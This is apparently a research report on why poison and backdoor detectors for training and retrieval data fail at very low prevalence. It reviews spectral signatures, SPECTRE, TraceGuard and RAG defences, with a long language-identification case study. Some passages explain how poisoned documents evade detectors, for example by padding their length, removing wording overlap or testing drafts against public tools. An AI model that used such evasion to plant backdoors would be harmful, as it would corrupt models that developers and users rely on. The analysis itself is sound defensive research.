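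Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, give an artificial example with one positive per 100 negatives. The detector's ROC curve looks excellent, with 99% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. More than half used unsuitable performance measures at least in part, and 10% clearly committed the base-rate fallacy. In a survey of the papers' authors, 77% of respondents agreed that the fallacy is common in security research.

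One alternative is to plot precision against recall and take the area under that curve, a measure closely related to average precision. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image-analysis software, gives an example with a ROC AUC of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32, which better reflects how a detector handles a rare class. However, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally better for rare classes. They show that it can unduly favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more common. For poison detection, this could mean favouring a detector that does well on the few sources that contain most of the test set's poison. The precision-recall curve also shifts with the prevalence of poison in the test set, as precision does.

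A simpler solution is to ignore the part of the ROC curve that nobody would use. Arp and colleagues recommend cutting the curve off at a false-positive rate that is tolerable in practice. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) sets the cut-off by the dataset's class imbalance. For poison at 1 ppm, this means a false-positive rate of about 1 in a million, a sensible limit because above it, false positives outnumber all the poisoned documents in the corpus. But measuring a detector's performance below the cut-off takes an enormous number of clean documents.

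### The cost of proving a low false-positive rate

Suppose someone runs a detector on *n* clean documents and it flags none of them. The true false-positive rate could still be above zero, because the test may simply have been too small to produce an error. If the true rate is *f* and the documents are independent, the chance of no errors is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which the chance is 5%:

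(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

*f* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A test with no errors on 1,000 clean documents only shows that the false positive rate is probably below 0.3%. A rate just under that would still produce almost 3 million false positives in the billion-document example.

| Clean documents tested, with no errors | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Precision at that limit (1 ppm, 90% recall) |
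|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 23% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 47% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 90% |

Showing that a detector's false positive rate is below 1 in a million therefore takes 3 million documents known to be clean. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the detector flags none of them, and a detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in a million would flag none only 5% of the time. If the detector flags one, the test needs about 4.7 million documents to support the same claim.

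Experiments usually use far fewer documents. In the part of their study that repeated each inserted document several times, Banaei and colleagues had only about 100 pairs for each number of repetitions. They point out that the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate therefore depends on one or two held-out documents, and on just one for documents repeated eight times or more. A threshold that depends on one document is a very rough estimate of the true 1% threshold, and it can't be used to estimate the threshold for a rate of 1 in a million.

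The defender also can't easily be sure that the test documents are clean. At a prevalence of 1 ppm, a random sample of 3 million web documents contains about three poisoned ones. This matters little when counting errors, because reviewers only need to examine the documents that the detector flags (although they may not recognise well-written poison). It matters much more when setting the threshold. If the defender sets the threshold so that only one in a million sampled documents exceeds it, three documents will lie above it, and these may be the three poisoned ones. The threshold would then be too high to catch much of the poison.

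A large sample is little use if it differs from the documents the detector will run on. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) is about a detector for attacks on the stored memory of AI agents. The first version of the study measured false positives only on sessions in which a defence had stopped an attack. In a follow-up, the detector flagged about 39% of 4,360 ordinary sessions. It raised a flag whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending something, which agents often have to do in normal work.

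Arp and colleagues demonstrated a subtler version of this mistake with detectors for malicious Android apps. In one dataset, the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. In another, all the apps came from Google's store. Recall for Drebin, a well-known detector, fell from 96% on the first dataset to 85% on the second, and the published precision figures imply that its false-positive rate doubled, from about 0.3% to 0.6%. Drebin had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. A poison detector could make the same mistake if, for example, its clean test documents all came from Wikipedia and its poisoned ones from a script.

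### Whether low precision matters

Low precision was a serious problem for Axelsson because every alarm took up somebody's time. Reviewing 10 million flagged documents would be just as impractical, taking about 833,000 hours at 12 an hour, the rate Erbacher used for network alarms. But a developer can delete flagged documents without reading them, losing only the deleted text.

A false-positive rate of 1% looks acceptable when judged by how much clean text is lost. Precision is only 0.009%, but 99% of the clean text remains. Developers discard far more for other reasons. Olmo 3's final training mix used only about a third of the web documents left after filtering and deduplication, so its developers could easily have replaced a lost 1%. Most developers would probably accept that loss if it prevented a backdoor.

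*CleanBase* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious documents in databases that a model searches for answers, supports the argument that wrongly removing clean documents may have a negligible effect if other documents contain the same information. Web text is often redundant in this way. For example, a filter can remove one of a thousand summaries of a popular film without much harm.

The argument is weaker when the losses are concentrated in particular kinds of text. Suppose one language makes up 0.5% of a billion-document corpus, and a detector flags 60% of the documents in that language but only 0.7% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, but the corpus loses 3 million of its 5 million documents in that language.

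A similar concern is losing text that is hard to replace. Going by the figures from Graf and colleagues, 1% of Dolma 3 is about fifteen times as many documents as all of its Wikipedia pages, so whether losing 1% matters depends on which documents are lost. Losing the only detailed descriptions of a rare disease would matter more than losing old forum posts.

Checking whether a detector discards some groups' documents more often than others requires much less testing than proving a false-positive rate of 1 in a million. If a detector flags 1% of one group's documents and 5% of another's, it should flag about 10 in a sample of 1,000 from the first group and about 50 in a sample of the same size from the second. A thousand clean documents from each language or type of source would be enough to tell these rates apart, so a developer willing to lose 1% of the corpus has little reason to skip this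 check.

Losses can also add up across detectors. A developer might want to use several, since each may work against only one kind of attack. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of clean documents would together remove 9.6% of them if their errors were independent. If the corpus has no poison in it, the developer loses this text without removing any poison. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for poisoned image-and-caption data, removed between 5% and 10% of the examples in clean datasets from a single source, and 20% when the clean examples came from a mixture of sources.

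Deleting flagged documents also does little to show whether anyone attacked the corpus. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a billion clean documents produce about 10 million flags, and this number would vary by roughly 3,000 by chance. The 900 flags from a real attack would be too few to distinguish from that variation. A developer could therefore remove most of the poison without learning that it was there. A single flagged page would also not be good grounds for blocking a website.

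A detector might do better by scoring documents in groups. Banaei and colleagues found that evidence too weak to settle whether a model had trained on one document became strong when they combined it across many. The AUC of their plain score rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.990 for groups of 20. A poisoning attack needs hundreds of documents that teach the model the same thing, so scoring them together would give a detector much more evidence. But Banaei and colleagues knew in advance which documents belonged together. A defender would first have to find the right few hundred among a billion, and every other group examined could raise a false alarm.

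## Language identification on web crawls: accurate in tests, about 5% precise in use

A developer who wants web text in a rare language must find it among billions of pages in other languages. The arithmetic is the same as for poisoned documents, but the results are much easier to check, because a speaker of the language can usually tell whether a sentence is in it. So researchers have measured precision on a real web crawl instead of calculating it from an assumed prevalence.

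*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner et al., 2020) describes Google's attempt to collect web text in a thousand languages. Earlier researchers had reported average F1 scores above 90% for as many as 1,366 languages. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.) Google's own classifiers did about as well. The largest had an average F1 of 90.4% and a median of 97.9% on held-out text in 1,629 language varieties.

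The team then ran a classifier for 224 languages, with a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. The classifier labelled every sentence, and the team kept only those whose label matched the most common label in their document. For each of 17 mostly rare languages, speakers of that language or a closely related one then judged a sample of at least 100 sentences. The median precision was 5.5%. Only 1% of the sentences labelled Zhuang were Zhuang, and only 5% of those labelled Oromo were Oromo. The judges found no Guinea-Bissau Creole, although finding none in a sample of 100 sentences only shows that precision is probably below 3%.

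Other web datasets have the same problem. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited several of them. According to the summary of the audit in *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2023), a significant fraction of the language collections had less than half of their sentences in the correct language, and smaller languages tended to have worse data.

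### How much of the drop comes from rarity

Caswell and colleagues illustrate the effect of rarity with a hypothetical classifier that has 99% precision, 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.01% on a balanced test set. They assume that 10,000 of the web's 100 billion pages are in the target language. The classifier finds 9,900 of these pages but also flags 0.01% of the rest, or 10 million pages, so its precision falls from 99% to just under 0.1%.

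The classifier has the same error rates in both cases. A test set with equal amounts of text in about 100 languages would give the 99% figure, because about 1% of the text would be in the target language. On the web, the target language makes up 0.1 ppm of the text, a tenth of the prevalence in the billion-document poison example.

This calculation shows how much rarity alone can lower precision, but it doesn't fully explain the measured 5.5%. The team found several other causes, which mainly raise the false-positive rate.

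One cause of the low precision is domain mismatch. The classifiers were trained on fairly clean text, but the web is full of junk, and they tended to mislabel a different kind of junk as each rare language. About 91% of the text labeled Varhadi looked like it came from badly decoded PDF files, and 93% of the text labeled Dimli contained HTML code.

The models were also too simple. They relied on counts of n-grams, which are short runs of characters. One of the most common n-grams in Oromo is "essa", so the classifier labeled English sentences about essays as Oromo. Half of the sentences in the Oromo collection contained the word "essay" at least three times.

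Similar languages caused further errors. Nigerian Pidgin is hard to distinguish from English, which is far more common online. Most of the text labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, because the classifier's training data included those languages only in Cyrillic.

Caswell and colleagues do not say how much each cause contributed, and their figures support only a rough estimate. On clean test text, their 212-language n-gram model had an average false-positive rate of about 0.011% and a recall of 97.6%. If those rates had held on the web, precision would have been 5.5% for a language that makes up about 6 ppm of sentences. If a language with that precision is more common, extra errors on web text must explain part of the low figure. Nobody knows the true shares of these languages well enough to separate the two effects.

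The causes also compound each other. If some kind of garbled page makes up 10 ppm of the web and a classifier assigns all of it to a language that makes up 1 ppm, the junk will outnumber the real text ten to one. A poison detector's false positives could similarly come mostly from a few odd kinds of page that its developers never thought to test.

Rarity lowers precision less when the target has a feature that almost nothing else has. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, is the only language written in its script, and its precision was 98.8% without further filtering. Cherokee also has its own script, but its precision was only 16% because people decorate English text with Cherokee letters that resemble Latin ones. A clean test set would not include such text, so either script would have seemed enough to identify its language.

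### Word lists with tunable precision

The team's first remedy was to check each sentence against a list of words. The simpler version works in three steps:

1. Compile a list of known words in the language, sorted by frequency and corrected by people. The median list had about 15,000 words.
2. Calculate what share of the words in a sentence are on the list.
3. Discard the sentence if the share is below a threshold, which the team set at 20% for its evaluation.

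This check removes garbled text and sentences in unrelated languages. For example, an English sentence about essays contains the letters "essa" but hardly any Oromo words, so the check removes it from the Oromo data. But the check fails for closely related languages, because most English sentences contain many words that also exist in Nigerian Pidgin.

For those cases, the team made short lists of distinctive words. A word scores highly if it is common in the target language, occurs in few other languages and is rare on the web as a whole, as estimated from 7 million random web sentences. "Wetin", for example, is common in Nigerian Pidgin but does not occur in English. The filter keeps any sentence that contains at least one word on the list. The team added words to each list, highest score first, until the filter kept a chosen share of sentences known to be in the language, 90% in the evaluation.

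Either filter can be made more precise, by raising the 20% threshold or shortening the list of distinctive words, but it then also removes more text that is in the right language. Caswell and colleagues chose their settings somewhat arbitrarily, for illustration, and found that the best trade-off differed between languages.

### Transformer models

The other remedy was a better classifier. The team trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to identify the language of labelled text. At the same time, they trained it on the noisy text that the old classifier had collected, using a self-supervised task, which needs no labels. This exposed the model to the kind of web text it would have to classify. A version that covered 624 languages cut the average false-positive rate on clean test text in the same 212 languages from about 0.011% to 0.006%.

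The team used this model to filter what the old classifier had collected. The table gives the human-judged precision for some of the 17 languages, followed by the published medians.

| Language | No added filter | At least 20% known words | A distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divehi | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Ahirani | 49.1% | 38.2% | 46.0% | 96.4% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
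| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Aymara | 2.1% | 86.2% | 76.4% | 94.6% |
| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Median precision | 5.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 71.2% |
| Median recall on clean test text | 100% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 98.7% |

The medians don't show how much the results varied by language. The transformer did best on Bhojpuri and Swiss German, which both have much more common relatives, while word lists did better on Oromo and on English in Cherokee letters. The medians also match the individual results only without Cherokee. With all 17 languages, the transformer still raised the median by a large amount, from 6.0% to 60.3%.

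Larger models aren't always better at distinguishing closely related languages. Common Crawl describes a recent study on identifying 11 varieties of Nahuatl, in which simple n-gram models were competitive with transformers.

### How much recall the filters cost

On clean test text, the transformer's median loss was only 1.3% of correct sentences. But the published figures imply much larger losses on web text for some languages. Of every 1,000 sentences that the old classifier had labelled Ahirani, a language of western India, about 491 were really Ahirani. The transformer removed 86.6% of these sentences, leaving 134, of which about 129 were Ahirani. It therefore kept only about 26% of the real Ahirani, compared with 98.6% on clean test text.

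The same calculation gives about 43% for Surjapuri and 96% for Kinyarwanda. These are rough estimates from small samples, and judges who spoke only a related language may have accepted too many sentences. For languages that started at 5% or less, the samples contain too few correct sentences for the calculation to be informative. Still, a loss as large as Ahirani's is hard to attribute to chance, and a test on clean text did not show it.

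For the final collection, the team applied the known-words filter and then the transformer. Outside the 100 languages with the most data, the transformer reduced 3.2 billion sentences to 600 million, and the median language from 970,000 sentences to 100,000. OSCAR, an existing dataset built with a cautious classifier, had a median precision of about 89% in its 30 smallest languages, but the median language in that group had fewer than 40 sentences.

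Newer pipelines still face this trade-off. *FineWeb2* used word lists for about 1,900 languages, and manual inspection showed that some were too strict. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) reports the results of running a filter for French-based creoles on both the documents FineWeb2 kept and those it removed. Only 7,800 of the 20,400 documents kept as Mauritian Creole passed, and most of the raw data appeared to be repetitive noise. But 351,000 of the removed documents labelled Haitian Creole passed, compared with 222,800 of those kept. Passing the filter doesn't prove that a document is good text, but FineWeb2 may well have discarded more usable Haitian Creole than it kept.

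### Current tools on real web text

No large test set of labelled web text existed when the Google team did its work. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) provide one in *CommonLID*. It has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, labelled by more than 80 volunteers, mostly native speakers. The researchers tested eight widely used tools on it and on older test sets.

GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2, had an average F1 of 96.5% on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, but 68.6% on CommonLID, a set of web text. Both figures cover only languages that GlotLID supports, but the two sets of languages differ, so the difficulty of web text may not explain the whole gap. CLD2, a tool released in 2013 that covers fewer languages, had the best score on CommonLID, 79.3%. GlotLID mislabelled a list of football clubs on an English page as Banjar, a language of Borneo.

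General-purpose language models don't solve the problem either. On a sample from the combined test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) had an F1 of 91.8% on 76 widely supported languages, compared with 93.5% for GlotLID. On African languages, it scored 66.6%, compared with 90.6% for GlotLID. Newer models may do better, but running one on every document in a crawl would be expensive.

CommonLID contains far more text in rare languages than a random sample of the web would, so its F1 scores do not estimate precision on a crawl. A low score on the test reflects difficult text, and the rarity of these languages on a crawl would reduce precision further. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues could not use a random sample because volunteers would have had to read far too many pages to find any in their language. Instead, they used existing classifiers and an existing dataset to choose text for labelling. The test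 therefore lacks text that all of these methods miss, which probably makes recall look better than it is.

Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, revised their language classifier to fix errors that appeared when they used an earlier version to build HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual dataset. Manual inspection had shown that half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script, because the earlier version recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic. The label for Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, had become what they call a "trash bin" for noise and unsupported languages. The new version has labels for 194 languages and another for text that isn't in any language.

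They also tried keeping a text only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID gave it the same label. On FastSpell, a test set for telling similar languages apart in web documents, this reduced the average false-positive rate to 0.15%, from 0.25% for OpenLID-v3 alone and 0.35% for GlotLID alone. Average recall fell slightly, from about 90% to 88%, but some languages lost far more text in other tests. In a test on languages of Italy, requiring agreement removed 45% of the Venetian text and left the amounts of Ligurian and Friulian roughly unchanged. On Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian posts from Twitter, the two tools never agreed, so requiring agreement would have discarded every post.

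### Why the field reports false-positive rates

Caswell and colleagues recommended that developers judge classifiers by recall and false-positive rate, because precision on a balanced test set is misleading for a crawl. Burchell and colleagues report false-positive rates for this reason, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues use them alongside F1. Fedorova and colleagues report precision as well as false-positive rates, but they cite the same argument against relying on precision.

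The classifier that Burchell and colleagues released had a high average F1, 0.93 over 201 languages, but its average false-positive rate of about 0.033% would still make it imprecise for rare languages. For a language that makes up one millionth of a crawl, precision would be at most about 0.3%, even with perfect recall.

The false-positive rate has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of text in the other languages. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID's average rate was 0.1% on 76 languages and 0.006% on 1,351, even though its F1 was lower on the larger set. With more languages, the errors are spread over more labels, and each label's errors are divided by a larger amount of text from other languages. The rates are therefore comparable only between classifiers tested on the same languages.

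Caswell and colleagues suggest measuring the false-positive rate separately for the most common languages online, for example as the share of English sentences that a classifier labels as Nigerian Pidgin. Developers of a poison detector could do the same for forum posts, source code or product pages, then weight each rate by how common that kind of document is in the corpus they want to filter.

### Where the comparison with poison fails

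A list of distinctive words keeps working as a language filter after it is published, because people writing Nigerian Pidgin use "wetin" whether or not a filter is looking for it. But someone planting poison can read the same kind of list and avoid everything on it, or test drafts against a public detector until one passes.

Language researchers also have labelled examples, while examples of poison come mostly from attacks that researchers designed themselves. The Google team's classifiers failed on the web even with an average of 800,000 tokens of training text per language. The classifier mistook Kazakh in Arabic script for Uyghur because it had never seen Kazakh in that script and chose the nearest label it had. A poison detector may likewise label a new kind of poisoned document "clean".

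Language labels are also far easier to check than poisoning flags. At a precision of 5%, a speaker who reads 100 sentences will find about five in the right language. In the billion-document example, a 1% false-positive rate gave a precision of 0.009%, so reviewers would have to read about 33,000 flagged documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned. Some sentences are hard even for speakers because they are valid in two languages. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example of "Je to obrovský problém", which means "It is a huge problem" in both Czech and Slovak. A speaker can see that such a sentence is ambiguous, but the text of a document may not show whether someone planted it.

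The lower starting point also makes the remedies less useful. Raising precision from 5.5% to 71.2% multiplies the odds that a flagged item is correct by about 42. The same increase in odds would raise a poison detector's precision from 0.009% to only about 0.4%.

Low precision is less serious for a poison filter than for a language project. A language project keeps the text its classifier flags, so at 5% precision its corpus is mostly junk, whereas a poison filter's false positives add no junk to the corpus. But missed documents matter more for poison, because a language project that misses a few hundred pages only ends up with a slightly smaller corpus.

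## Published poison detectors and the false-positive rates they report

At a prevalence of 1 ppm and 90% recall, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 1.1 million for half of the documents it flags to be poisoned. Researchers mostly report rates between 1% and 20% for poison detectors, which are at least 10,000 times higher. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of these detectors check images, image-caption pairs or documents that a model looks up to answer a question, and poison is far more common in the test data than it would be in a pretraining corpus. But some would also fail on rare poison for reasons unrelated to their false-positive rates.

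### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) introduced an early method that researchers still use as a baseline. The paper uses CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 for each of ten labels. Adding 250 poisoned images to one label was enough to make a classifier mislabel more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger.

The method relies on the network's internal representation of each image, a list of numbers computed by one of its later layers. It has six steps:

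1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, compute the representation of every image and subtract the label's average.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the number of poisoned images that the defender assumes.
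6. Train a new network on what remains.

In the team's tests, this removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images. The new network mislabelled images with the trigger about as rarely as a network trained on clean data.

The method works because a group of similar outliers stretches the data in one direction. Suppose that poisoned images are a share *ε* of a label's images, and that their average representation is a distance *Δ* from the clean average. The poison then adds the following variance along the line between the two averages:

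added variance = *ε* × (1 − *ε*) × *Δ*²

If this is large compared with the variance of clean images, step 3 finds a direction close to that line, and the poisoned images get the highest scores.

### Why the signal disappears at 1 ppm

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

*Δ*² ≥ 6*σ*² ÷ *ε*

where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11*σ* apart. At 1 ppm, they have to be about 2,450*σ* apart.

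The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so the method may work with a smaller distance. But rarer poison gives a weaker signal regardless of the constant. Poison at a distance of 11*σ* adds about 5.7*σ*² of variance when it makes up 5% of the data, but only 0.00012*σ*² at 1 ppm. At 1 ppm, ordinary differences between clean documents would therefore determine which direction step 3 finds. Poison that rare would have to lie 1,000*σ* from the clean average to add even *σ*² of variance.

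In tests on images, the method failed at shares of poison much higher than 1 ppm. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, added different numbers of poisoned images to the 5,000 clean ones for a CIFAR-10 label. With 512 or more, the method removed the backdoor completely. With 64 to 256, or about 1% to 5% of the number of clean images, it removed clean images instead, and the attack then worked better than with no defence. This conflicts with the good results Tran and colleagues report for 250 images, perhaps because the networks or triggers differed.

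*SPECTRE* also improves detection by estimating how clean data varies, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much, and rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in all directions. Large variation among clean images then no longer masks the poison. In the same experiment, this removed the backdoor at every number of poisoned images tested.

The rescaling doesn't solve the rarity problem, though, because the variance that poison adds is still proportional to its share. The theoretical guarantee for the estimate also requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of dimensions divided by the square of the poison share. At 1 ppm, even ten dimensions would require on the order of 100 trillion documents.

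Researchers have since tried spectral signatures on text. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) covers models of source code and includes attacks that poison only 1% of the training data, which is still 10,000 ppm.

### What the removal quota costs

Both methods remove a fixed quota of 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples, so they remove clean data even when that number is right and they catch every poisoned example. If the defender assumes 250 poisoned images for each CIFAR-10 label, the quota is 375 per label. Since the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, spectral signatures removes 375 images from each of the ten. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

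A quota can also remove nothing but clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which 100 of the images with one label were poisoned, and the defence removed the highest-scoring 15% of the images with that label, or 135 images. For most of the attacks tested, none of the 135 was poisoned, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 15 poisoned images. The test favoured the defence, because the researchers specified which label to check.

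If a defender assumed that 5% of a billion-document corpus was poisoned, the quota would be 75 million documents, at most 1,000 of them poisoned. A defender who somehow knew that the true share was 1 ppm could set the quota at 1,500. With a perfect ranking, this would remove all the poison and only 500 clean documents. But a realistic ranking puts many strange clean documents at the top, so a quota of 1,500 would catch only about 140 of the 1,000 poisoned documents with the bell-curve detector from the earlier example, which has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

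Pretraining documents don't come with labels, so the defender would have to group them some other way or treat the whole corpus as one group. The defender would also have to train a model on the unfiltered corpus before filtering it.

### The habit of testing at 5%

Newer detectors often work without an assumed share of poisoned data, but researchers commonly test them at a false-positive rate of 5%. *TraceGuard*, for example, compares individual warning signs by how much poison each catches when it flags 5% of clean examples. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) uses the same rate to compare defences for retrieval systems, in which a language model looks up documents before answering.

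Using the same false-positive rate makes detectors comparable, and 5% isn't unreasonable for retrieval. Poison made up 1.5% to 2.3% of Kumar and Sahaym's document collections, but the detectors checked only the ten documents retrieved for each question, and 9% to 75% of those were poisoned. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 95% if half of the documents are poisoned, but 0.0018% if one in a million is.

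The actual rate can also differ a lot from the intended one. Kumar and Sahaym set several thresholds from small samples of clean documents and measured the false-positive rates on four collections, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law:

| Detector | Intended rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 0.3% |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% |
| RAGDefender | None specified | 5.7% |
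| TrustRAG, first stage | None specified | 24.4% |
| Check for contradictions between documents | None specified | 42.0% |

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* presents RAGuard, which sets its thresholds from reference texts. DRS looks for documents that differ from clean ones in directions where clean documents hardly vary.

An earlier version of the DRS test flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents at an intended false-positive rate of 1%. Kumar and Sahaym had calibrated it on 199 clean documents, too few to estimate variation in 384 dimensions properly, so the directions with little variation were mostly noise. With a larger sample and a corrected threshold, the rate on medical documents fell to 3.5%.

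A small test can also make a detector look better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer made no errors on the original medical benchmark, but each test covered 40 questions with ten documents each. Even if all 400 documents had been clean, the 3 ÷ *n* rule would put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 0.75%, or 7.5 million false positives in a billion documents. Some were poisoned, so the real limit is higher.

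Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of retrieval defences and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

### How a good ranking can fail at a fixed threshold

The main result in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* concerns a detector that ranks documents well but classifies them poorly. In the original medical benchmark, the poisoned documents were shorter than nearly all the clean ones. A rule that used only word count separated the two groups perfectly, and so did the researchers' own scorer.

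They then padded the poisoned documents with meaningless filler to even out the lengths. The scorer's AUC was still 0.953, but at the threshold in use it missed 98.6% of the poison.

The two figures are compatible because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose clean documents score about 0.001 and poisoned ones 0.99, with the threshold at 0.5. If a change in length lowers the poisoned documents' scores to 0.05, they still rank above every clean document, but the detector no longer flags any of them. The scorer failed in a similar way because it had learned to associate shortness with poison. After retraining without document length, it missed only 2.6% of the lengthened documents.

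The defender could instead lower the threshold until the scorer flags 5% of clean documents. The scorer would then miss 32.1% of the poison. This can be a reasonable fix for a retrieval system, but not for someone who wants to review the flags from a billion-document corpus.

When the researchers removed both the difference in length and a second clue, the scorer's AUC on the medical documents fell to 0.503. That is about the same as guessing, so no threshold would help in this case.

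This evidence is limited because the most dramatic result comes from the researchers' own scorer, and a different type of model trained on the same features still caught all the lengthened documents. The problem is therefore not inevitable, but it also affects TrustRAG, whose first stage missed none of the medical poison before the lengths were evened out and 82.7% afterward.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

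The second clue was an overlap in wording between the poisoned documents and the test question. A detector can score well by checking for this overlap, even if it can't recognise false or malicious content. The researchers removed only the overlap from poisoned passages released with a well-known attack on the general-knowledge collection. RAGuard's AUC then fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of poison it missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

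Such shortcuts are common. Of the 21 evaluations in the survey, eight used poison with this overlap and five used poison that stood out by its length or repetition. Two used neither, and for the other six the published information wasn't enough to tell. In one evaluation, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999.

Kumar and Sahaym suggest measuring these clues before running any detector, by comparing the poisoned set with the clean one. This check helps identify an easy benchmark, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular detector will perform. It pointed in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and detector. Kumar and Sahaym also used their own versions of several published detectors, which may behave differently from the originals.

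A detector for pretraining poison could learn the same kind of shortcut. For example, the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments were about eight times as long as those in the agent experiments. A detector trained on one set might do very well on held-out examples from that set but miss most of the other because the lengths differ.

Shortcuts can also hide the effect of the choice of threshold. If a benchmark is so easy that every clean document scores near 0 and every poisoned one near 1, all thresholds in between give the same result. Kumar and Sahaym used three rules to set their scorer's threshold, and in 12 of 26 tests all three led to the same decision on every document. Such tests can't show which threshold would work on harder data.

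### TraceGuard, with and without poison

*TraceGuard* removes poison from collections of image-caption pairs without being told how much there is. It assumes that a successful attack needs many examples that teach the model the same thing. Six features measure signs of this, such as an unusual phrase that recurs in many captions, or images that resemble each other while their captions don't. The method ranks all examples by combinations of these features, looks for ones near the top of several rankings, and then chooses how many to remove.

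The researchers tested the method on 19 attacks. Eight targeted image-text pretraining or retrieval, nine targeted the fine-tuning of models that generate text about images, and two came from research on image-only models. On average, the method removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Of the three other filters, the one that caught the most poisoned examples removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean ones.

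These are strong results for the data tested, but high recall did not always stop the attack. In one case, the filter caught 91.3% of the poison, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run with the same attack, removing all the poison reduced the success rate to 1.55%, so the poison that the filter missed was evidently enough to plant the behaviour.

The average also depends on which model turns the images and captions into numbers. For one attack, switching to another standard model raised the share of clean examples removed from 4.5% to 53.3%. For another attack, a different replacement model lowered recall from 100% to 1%.

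The results on clean data are more worrying for anyone hoping to use such a filter on a web corpus. The 20% loss on a clean mixture of four equally large sources, mentioned earlier, was very unevenly distributed:

| Source in the mixture | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training images | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation images | 5.7% |

CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, lost only 5.0% of its examples when the researchers filtered it on its own. The loss probably differs because the method ranks examples against the rest of the collection, so ordinary examples from one source can look unusual next to those from other sources. A pretraining corpus mixes far more kinds of source, so filtering could remove most of one source even if the overall loss is only 5% or 10%. Testing each source separately would not reveal this.

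The method also has trouble with small amounts of poison. When the researchers varied the poisoning rate for one attack, it caught none of the poison at any of the four rates they tried between 0% and 5%, while still removing 10% of the data. Rarity can't fully explain this, because in the main test the method caught all the poison from the same attack when it made up about 0.3% of the data (still 3,000 ppm), going by the published removal rates.

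The detector's first cut always selects at least 1% of the data, which would be a weakness if only 1 ppm were poisoned. From a billion documents, it would select at least 10 million, of which at most 1,000 could be poisoned. A later step can narrow the selection if a rare phrase recurs in enough of the selected examples, but a phrase found only in the poison would occur in at most one in 10,000 of them.

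### When clean documents agree

TRACE, the retrieval defence from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, also uses the idea that poisoned examples reinforce each other. It checks the five documents retrieved for a question and raises an alert if the same words strongly influence the model's answer in several of them. In a balanced setting, it caught 88.1% of attacks and raised false alerts on 13.2% of clean questions, averaged over three models. A stricter setting reduced the false-positive rate to 7.7%.

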